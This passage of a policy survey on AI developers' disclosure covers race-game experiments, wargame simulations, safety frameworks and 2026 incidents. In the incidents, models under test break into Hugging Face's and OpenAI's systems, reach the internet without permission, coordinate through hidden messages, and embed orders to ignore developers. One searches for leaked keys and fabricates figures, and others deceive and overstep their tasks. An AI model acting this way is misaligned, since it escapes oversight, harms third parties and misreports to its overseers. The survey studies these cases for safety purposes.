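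The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The player who has gone further wins 100 points, and players who tie share them.

Choosing Unsafe has a downside only at this stage, when the winner, but not the loser, may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20% chance of losing everything.

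In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, players have a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with a setback risk of under 7%. That player's expected reward is about 103 points, while the careful player gets 8.6. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 27.

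### What changed people's choices

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. This group took more risks in a simple comparison, but the difference is not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. About 69% of this group were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk. The researchers measured players' attitude to risk beforehand by offering them a choice of six gambles, and it did not predict how they raced.

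The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to turn an even chance into about 70%. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which also allows for lasting differences between pairs. Still, Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on this kind of mirroring, since its firms hold back only while they can see their rivals doing the same.

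The paper's title claims that falling behind makes people reckless, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had themselves just chosen Unsafe, leaders were instead estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect. A follow-up could test whether falling behind causes recklessness by giving some players a head start at random.

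People also responded to incentives much less sharply than theory suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game. If its players copy success strongly, almost everyone chooses Unsafe when the maximum risk is 60%, and almost nobody does at 90%. At 90%, the winner can expect fewer points than the loser. For example, a player who starts Safe and then copies a rival who always chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points over nine rounds, while the rival wins but can expect only 11.8. Real players barely distinguished the two risk levels. The model fits their behaviour only if its players copy success weakly and often try strategies at random. Developers may calculate their payoffs better than online volunteers do, but the gap between the theory and real behaviour is a reason to treat the exact thresholds in game-theoretic models with caution.

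### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and compared them with the people in the original experiment. They also trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race, and measured how much the prediction depended on the rival's last move.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Predictive weight of the rival's last move |
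|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did, but chose Unsafe far less often overall. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. The model played against itself and chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its rival's last move mainly indicated the risk level.

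The models' play was also less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven types, all of which occurred among the human players. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of these types, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A simulation that uses copies of one model for every company would therefore miss much of the disagreement among real people.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected the models' choices. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's chief executive, in six versions ranging from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Switching from the most cautious version to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A researcher who describes a simulated chief executive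 as "ambitious" may therefore be deciding the result in advance.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models may well do better, though five of them are small, cheap versions. The researchers also tried races with three to five companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors usually mean more danger, but GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. The payoffs also change with the number of companies, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

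The choice of model is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use AI models as stand-ins for developers. The same rules produce a careful industry with GPT-5-nano and a reckless one with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and the experiment does not show which model behaves more like a real company. Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as replacements for human participants, and they limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. A simulated finding deserves more weight if it still holds when the model and persona are changed.

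### Intelligence Rising

Players have more room to deceive each other in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players form four teams, which represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. On each turn, which covers about two years, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. A policy action can be anything the players think of, such as poaching a rival's researchers or blockading Taiwan. All teams commit to their actions before learning the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens,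 using dice and each team's scores for budget and for military, diplomatic and cyber power. Teams can keep actions or research secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them in private. A team that builds the most advanced kind of AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

According to the facilitators, deception was common, and in most games teams secretly used underhanded tactics while publicly criticising others for the same behaviour. Company teams worked hard to convince governments that AI safety mattered, then cut corners as the finish approached. Teams playing American companies went behind their government's back more often than teams playing Chinese ones. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not. Government teams seldom made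 auditing the companies a priority.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Games tended to end better when teams paused before anyone had reached that level, or when the governments coordinated. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that restraint is harder if an industry leaves it until late.

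When all research was public, a race between the companies almost always developed. This counts against *AI 2040*'s proposal to reduce racing by publishing research, but doesn't refute it. Each team in the game has its own victory conditions, so companies still have a reason to race after sharing their algorithms. The proposal also includes an agreement between the governments to slow down, which few games had.

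The evidence from Intelligence Rising is highly subjective, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. Three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote up the lessons. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the rest. Each then listed their impressions separately, and they grouped the results. They often report that something happened in "most" games without giving a count.

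Some of the results also follow from the design. The game's makers set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made technology advance faster than they expected. They offered secret actions as a standard move, which probably encouraged players to use them. Players also know a session will end soon, so they have little reason to protect a reputation for honesty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' observations are still useful as examples of how deception can arise, but they don't show how often real companies would deceive anyone.

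The players were better informed than most volunteers. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and four sessions were for AI companies. But these players came mostly from a narrow circle. The facilitators found players by word of mouth, about half the sessions took place in Britain, and five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. If even these players refused to delay a launch, people less interested in safety might be no more willing. However, players who expect companies to behave badly may act out that expectation.

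### Wargames between language models

The facilitators took nearly four years to run 43 sessions. Language models can now play similar open-ended games in minutes, so a researcher can run the same crisis many times and change one detail. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced a program for this called Snow Globe. One AI model acts as moderator, and others play characters that the researcher describes in a few sentences. The players state their plans in ordinary language, and the moderator describes what happens next.

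Hogan and Brennen simulated a dispute between two invented countries 20 times for each of three combinations of leaders. War broke out once when both leaders wanted peace at all costs, 4 times when one was a hawk and 14 times when both were. Hogan and Brennen advise against trusting the exact frequencies. The hawks' instructions said their goals were worth starting a war for, so the result may show little more than that the models follow instructions.

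Snow Globe can give each player a separate, incomplete record of events. A researcher could use this to tell only the player representing one company about a dangerous test result and see whether that player informs the others. Hogan and Brennen's example about AI, an exercise on responding to an AI incident, has only one player, so there is no other player to deceive.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closer to testing honesty, although its subject is nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They assess their opponent's credibility before they act, and they can signal restraint while preparing to escalate. A researcher could use the same setup to compare what a simulated AI company says about slowing down with what it does.

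A more recent simulation includes the rest of the AI industry. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models six AI developers, an organisation that tests their products, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models make the strategic decisions, such as how a developer divides its budget between research, safety and product work, while the customers follow fixed rules. The software keeps public information separate from each developer's private beliefs and hides the products' true abilities from all the participants.

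Dave and colleagues used the simulation to study benchmarks, the standard tests that rank AI models. Keeping test questions private brought scores closer to customers' real satisfaction on most benchmarks, but moved them further from it on a few. The simulation is less useful for studying candour because its rules determine what outsiders learn. It always publishes a developer's best score so far, and news of an accident reaches customers, funders and the regulator at once. If developers could choose which accidents to report, researchers could use the same software to study the withholding of information. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions, which seems right for all methods of this kind.

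### How closely players resemble a company

The opportunity to hide something varies a great deal between these studies:

| Study | Players | What a player can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Online participants | Nothing, once both have chosen |
| Pham and colleagues | AI models | Nothing, once all have chosen |
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly people interested in AI, including students and some AI company groups | Research, policy actions and broken agreements |
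| Hogan and Brennen | AI models, with people as an option | Whatever the designer leaves out of the others' records |
| Dave and colleagues | AI models and fixed rules | Plans and beliefs, but not accidents |

A scenario takes for granted that developers will look for danger, understand what they find, report it and act on it. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tests only the last step, because the game shows both players the exact risk. The deception that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising describe involves secret research and broken promises, and they don't report how often a company team found evidence of danger and kept it quiet.

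In the online experiment, the winner's prize was worth £2 and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a frontier developer has billions of dollars at stake and an accident could hurt many other people. Executives might be more careful than the players if they care about the victims or fear prosecution, or less careful because much of the harm would fall on others.

A lone volunteer, like a firm in the game-theoretic models, also has no colleagues. In a real company, a manager may decide whether a worrying test result is convincing, a lawyer may edit the description, and the board may never see it. Intelligence Rising's teams of two or three people have to agree, but they have no junior staff for a manager to overrule. It is unclear which way this biases the results, because a group can restrain a reckless leader but can also leave each member feeling that someone else is responsible.

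Comparisons within an experiment probably apply to companies better than absolute figures do. Online players chose Unsafe 56% of the time, but we can infer almost nothing from that figure about how often a developer will skip a safety test. People's tendency to copy a rival's carelessness is more likely to hold elsewhere, particularly because it has often appeared in experiments on other repeated games.

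### A test of candour

No published experiment seems to let people playing AI developers discover a danger and choose whether to report it. A modified version of the race could do this.

Before each round, a player could pay for a private test of their product, which would sometimes reveal a danger. The player could then publish the result, report it confidentially to a third player whose job is to protect the public, or say nothing. Players could also send messages that nobody can check, such as "our tests found no problems", which would let the experimenter count lies separately from omissions. The rival would see whatever was public and decide whether to speed up. If nobody dealt with a danger, it could reduce a donation to charity, so that outsiders would bear the harm.

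The experimenter would know what every test had found, so they could calculate the withholding rate directly. Changing one rule at a time would test several predictions from the theory of disclosure. Ding's model implies that a player with a large lead will withhold more than one without, so the experimenter should assign leads at random. Dye's model implies that players will hide fewer bad results when others can see that they ran a test. If Polinsky and Shavell are right, a rule that forces players to publish their results will make some of them stop testing. A version with no rival would show how much of the withholding is due to competition.

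Such an experiment needs a fairly large sample, because only players who find a danger can withhold one. Distinguishing a withholding rate of 50% from one of 65% by the usual statistical standards would require about 170 dangerous findings per group. If each player runs one test and one test in five finds a danger, that means 850 players per group. About 170 players per group would be enough if the experimenter instead asked all players, before they saw the result, what they would do in each case, and then carried out the choice that applied. However, people may be more honest about a hypothetical danger than about one they have just found.

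The experimenter could reasonably start with online participants, then repeat the game with safety researchers, product managers and lawyers in teams of three, where one member sees the test result, another decides what to publish, and any of them can leak the result. Language models could help find faults in the rules before anyone pays human players. They would be poor evidence on the withholding rate, because developers train them to be honest and they may report dangers that a company would keep quiet about.

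## What developers have disclosed, and what they have not

Outsiders cannot calculate a real company's withholding rate as an experimenter could, so researchers have compared what companies promised with what they later published. In July 2026, it emerged that models under test had broken into other companies' systems. Since then, there have also been enough incidents to examine how each one became known.

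### Promises and safety plans

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on this.

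Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a company that scored zero may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reason not to explain how it protects its model weights. The scores can also be too generous, because the method relies on companies' own documents and excludes leaks and press reports. A company that exaggerated its precautions would score well. The scores are therefore a better measure of how openly companies account for their promises than of whether they keep them.

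Twelve developers have also published safety frameworks, which are plans for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the frameworks for the organisation SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from leaving out things that a competitor has included, rather than from the difficulty young companies may have in meeting older industries' standards.

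The wording of the frameworks is more useful to a scenario writer than the scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that are not defined in measurable terms. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep developing without breaking any commitment that outsiders could hold it to. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They rated only documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework says.

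### Test results that outsiders struggle to interpret

Developers publish the results of many safety tests in model reports, also known as system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares them with STREAM, a standard that lists what an outsider needs to know to judge a test of chemical or biological abilities, such as how many questions it had and how well human experts did.

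The fullest account of a test in OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's. Seven of the criteria were not met for any test in any report. For instance, no report gave sample questions or specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these reports, so the figures are a baseline rather than a measure of compliance. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time. Some companies had published no report for their flagship models.

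Missing details can change what a reader concludes. An analyst relying on OpenAI's report would have missed o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1, at troubleshooting in virology. In the report, o3 scored 59%, the same as o1, on a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, ran a harder version that requires all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. This looks like an honest limitation, because OpenAI stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

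Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. Google DeepMind's original comparison showed steady progress, but not that the model had reached expert level.

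### What investors hear about

US law separately requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. In the peer-reviewed study *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how often AI incidents appear in companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They matched 307 incidents from a public database, built largely on press reports, to 21 US-listed companies, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

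The filings specifically identified only 4 of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%. Three more appeared only through a lawsuit or another legal consequence. For 278 incidents, the company discussed the relevant kind of technology or harm in general terms without mentioning the event, and only 84 of those passages matched both the technology and the harm. For the other 22, the filings contained nothing related. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure, and found nothing they had missed.

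The incidents were already public, and many were probably too small to matter to an investor in a company the size of Alphabet, so this result does not mean that companies withheld 98.7% of them. The study did not cover blogs, press releases or earnings calls, and Chincholikar and Chawla do not suggest that anyone broke the law. The incidents that companies did report in their filings tended to involve large sums or formal proceedings. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million at Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary.

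Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, asked the easier question of whether companies had disclosed the type of risk involved in an incident. They used language models to classify incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against human judgement. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had mentioned the type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or a concentration of power. The overall result depends partly on how finely risks are divided, since the share of incidents with no matching disclosure would fall from 50% to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counted.

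The difference between 67% and 2% makes sense if companies disclose what could cost them money. A system failure brings lawsuits and lost customers, whereas damage to public debate rarely leads anyone to sue. Investor disclosures are also unlikely to warn of the danger that Stix and colleagues describe, in which one company gains enormous power through its internal models, because its shareholders might profit greatly from that. But disclosure to investors can change behaviour where it applies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

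### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the warning signs back to May, when an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in a shared software store. Some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

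On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Staff responding to an outage on 4 July discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. OpenAI took the store offline and closed the holes it knew about, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

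Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own monitoring. On 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by an autonomous AI system and said the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face also informed law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI investigated further only after another internal alert on 19 July, and realised on 20 July that its own models were probably responsible. It informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

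OpenAI disclosed this publicly a day after making the connection. That was fast, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's software store in its evidence and might well have traced the attack itself. The more serious failure came earlier, when people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem several times and nobody put them together. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A duty to disclose known dangers would have achieved little in June, because the staff who had seen the alert did not think the test was dangerous enough to stop.

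OpenAI later disclosed facts that Hugging Face could not have discovered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the technical report, says that OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI also reported evidence that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in forbidden ways. These admissions are more credible because they are embarrassing. But by the time OpenAI made them, the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents, so it had reason to expect the facts to come out anyway.

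### The wiki and OpenAI's new reporting rules

A few weeks later, outsiders discovered an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and then roughly 17,000 posts from AI agents. The next day OpenAI acknowledged the incident and admitted that it had not made it public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks.

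If Reuters is right, this is the clearest known case from 2026 of a frontier developer knowing about an incident and not telling the public. That does not mean OpenAI intended to keep it secret forever, and no rule clearly required the company to report it. The Next Web points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category.

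On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six further incidents. In one, an unreleased model inserted instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. In another, a model looking for earnings figures searched the internet for leaked access keys, and when it still could not find the figures, it made them up. Constantin (2026) explains in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six involved unreleased models or training runs. Outsiders would have struggled to find most of these incidents, so the reports are better evidence of candour than the admission about Hugging Face, although they came less than two weeks after the embarrassment over the wiki.

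Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag a suspected case for review. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that the company will publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably have no fixed deadline. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership, but the appeal is of limited use if senior leadership made the decision.

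The deadlines also start only once someone notices the problem. According to Fried and Sabin, the earliest of the six incidents happened the previous October, while OpenAI says it observed all six in the last six months. If both are accurate, at least four months passed before anyone noticed the October incident, and the public heard about it nearly a year after it happened.

### What the law requires

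California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The definition mainly covers outcomes such as death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

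The deadlines in the table come from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) and from Fried and Sabin.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | EU authorities |
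| OpenAI's own framework | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |

OpenAI's framework covers events much less serious than those the laws cover, but OpenAI can change it at any time. The EU code binds only the companies that have signed it, though others must still show that they comply with the AI Act. Delaney and colleagues think the EU rules arguably cover models that a company uses only internally, but the text is less clear on this than California's.

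California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends that governments extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Such a rule might have required OpenAI to report the June alert or the July outage before its agents reached Hugging Face. GovAI also proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

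The quarterly summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires may also come too late. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Because summaries are due only every three months, the state could have received the one covering this use after the announcement.

Staff can sometimes disclose what developers have not. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection does not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper, as the whistleblower in *AI 2027* does, or most engineers in other departments. Companies can go further. In its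 *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI includes AI safety concerns, treats retaliation as misconduct, and asks staff to report even when they are unsure that something is wrong.

### A small fine and a large prize

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that make misleading statements the law forbids, fail to report an incident, or break their own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as breaking a framework.

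This is very little compared with the value of a release. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). That is about $1 million every ten minutes. Suppose a new model would add 5% to the company's revenue, and reporting a danger honestly would delay the release by four weeks. The delay would cost about $190 million in revenue. Even if only a fifth of this were profit, the company would lose $38 million, so a single fine would not deter it from hiding the danger even if exposure were certain.

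The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). For the same company, 3% is $1.5 billion. The expected fine exceeds the $190 million if the chance of receiving the maximum is above about 13%.

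The comparison leaves out other consequences of being caught, including lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation, which may well worry a company more than either fine. It also assumes that a regulator can prove what the company knew. But it suggests that California's law depends heavily on these other pressures, which are weakest for dangers that nobody outside the company is likely to discover.

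### When candour is expensive

Companies do sometimes report problems that cost them money. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. (This was a separate decision from the delay of another Astra model in August, after the Hugging Face breach.)

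Here a developer looked for a problem, recognised it, acted on it and publicly confirmed the reason, so all four assumptions behind an optimistic scenario held. The case also counts against the view that competitive pressure always overrides caution. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a company indifferent to safety might also have held it back. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The gap in its releases was therefore short.

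A rough calculation shows how much this objection matters. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or merely self-interested, and that a candid developer would shelve such a model 80% of the time. If a self-interested developer would do so only 10% of the time, news that the model was shelved should raise the observer's belief that the developer is candid from 50% to 89%. If a self-interested developer would shelve it 40% of the time to avoid annoying customers, that belief should rise only to 67%. A developer's decision is therefore much stronger evidence about its candour when safety and sales favour different choices, which was only partly true of GPT-6.1 Astra.

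In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

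This is good evidence that developers will take a serious danger to a government before telling the public, much as the theory of confidential channels recommends. A competent outside body also confirmed the claim, so nobody has to rely entirely on the companies' word. The disclosure is weaker evidence about whether companies would report their own failures, because finding a flaw in other people's cryptography shows how capable a company's models are, while a model escaping its test environment shows that the company has lost control of it. The public also cannot judge how promptly the companies reported without knowing when each made its discovery.

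A less dramatic case may be better evidence of candour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company paused access to an internal model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that tests before internal deployment had missed. The pause deprived OpenAI of a useful tool, and the post disclosed a weakness in its testing. Only people inside the company were using the model, so outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the problem themselves.

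### Counting only what surfaced

All these cases are publicly known. An incident that a company successfully concealed cannot appear in any database. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because whether a case is counted is related to what one wants to measure.

Uneven reporting makes simple comparisons between companies misleading. Suppose that one developer has 50 incidents and reports five, while another has ten and reports them all. In a public database, the second company would look twice as dangerous, even though it is safer and more honest. Trends over time can mislead in the same way. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs with improved methods for spotting misbehaviour. Some of the increase in reported incidents during 2026 must therefore come from more thorough searching.

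Chincholikar and Chawla began with 1,389 public incidents but kept only 307. They excluded 398 because the database named no identifiable company, 400 because they could not match the organisation with enough confidence, 243 because the company was private (as OpenAI and Anthropic were at the time), and the rest for other reasons. They warn that their rates apply only to the remaining group. Frontier developers are poorly represented in it, although Alphabet and Meta together account for more than half of the incidents.

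It is more revealing to ask who brought each incident to light. GovAI writes that the public learned of the recent ones through independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. For the cases with enough detail, the sources divide as follows:

| Who revealed it first | Incident | What the developer knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | Breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI had seen warning signs but had not connected them with the breach |
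| Outside researchers | Posts on the German wiki | OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters |
| The developer, after another company's disclosure | Break-ins by Anthropic's models | Anthropic had not noticed them until it searched its records |
| The developer | Agents' access to OpenAI's own systems; the six incidents of 16 September | OpenAI knew, though it may have noticed one of them months late |

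Axios reports that Meta also acknowledged, in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, that its models had hacked real systems during testing. No staff member openly disclosed any of the cases in the table, although Reuters may have had sources inside OpenAI for what its leadership knew. The lack of open disclosures by staff could mean that there was little left to leak, or that employees were afraid to speak.

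With enough cases, a table like this could be used to estimate how many incidents remain hidden. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose outsiders independently discover ten incidents at a company, four of which the company had already reported. This suggests that the company reports about 40% of its incidents. If it has reported 20 in all, the total would be about 50. Subtracting those 20 and the six that only outsiders found leaves about 24 unknown to the public.

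The method assumes that outsiders are as likely to find an incident the company has reported as one it has not. But a company has most reason to report the incidents that others would probably find anyway, so the two lists overlap too much and the estimate of what remains hidden is too low. The 40% also combines incidents the company concealed with ones it never noticed. Estimating the withholding rate would require counting only the incidents the company knew about. Of the cases in the table that outsiders revealed first, only the wiki clearly qualifies, and that depends on Reuters' account. One case is not enough to estimate a rate, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that developers promptly report everything they know.

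GovAI recommends that governments specify what data developers must preserve. Better records would help an investigator establish when staff first noticed a problem and whom they told. But outsiders could find the wiki posts only because the agents had written them on a public website. If a company's tests show that a model can help someone make a pathogen, there is no victim to complain and no trace for a researcher to follow. The incidents of 2026 therefore provide almost no information about how often developers withhold such findings. To learn more, someone would need access to the companies' internal test results.

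## Outside assessments made with inside access

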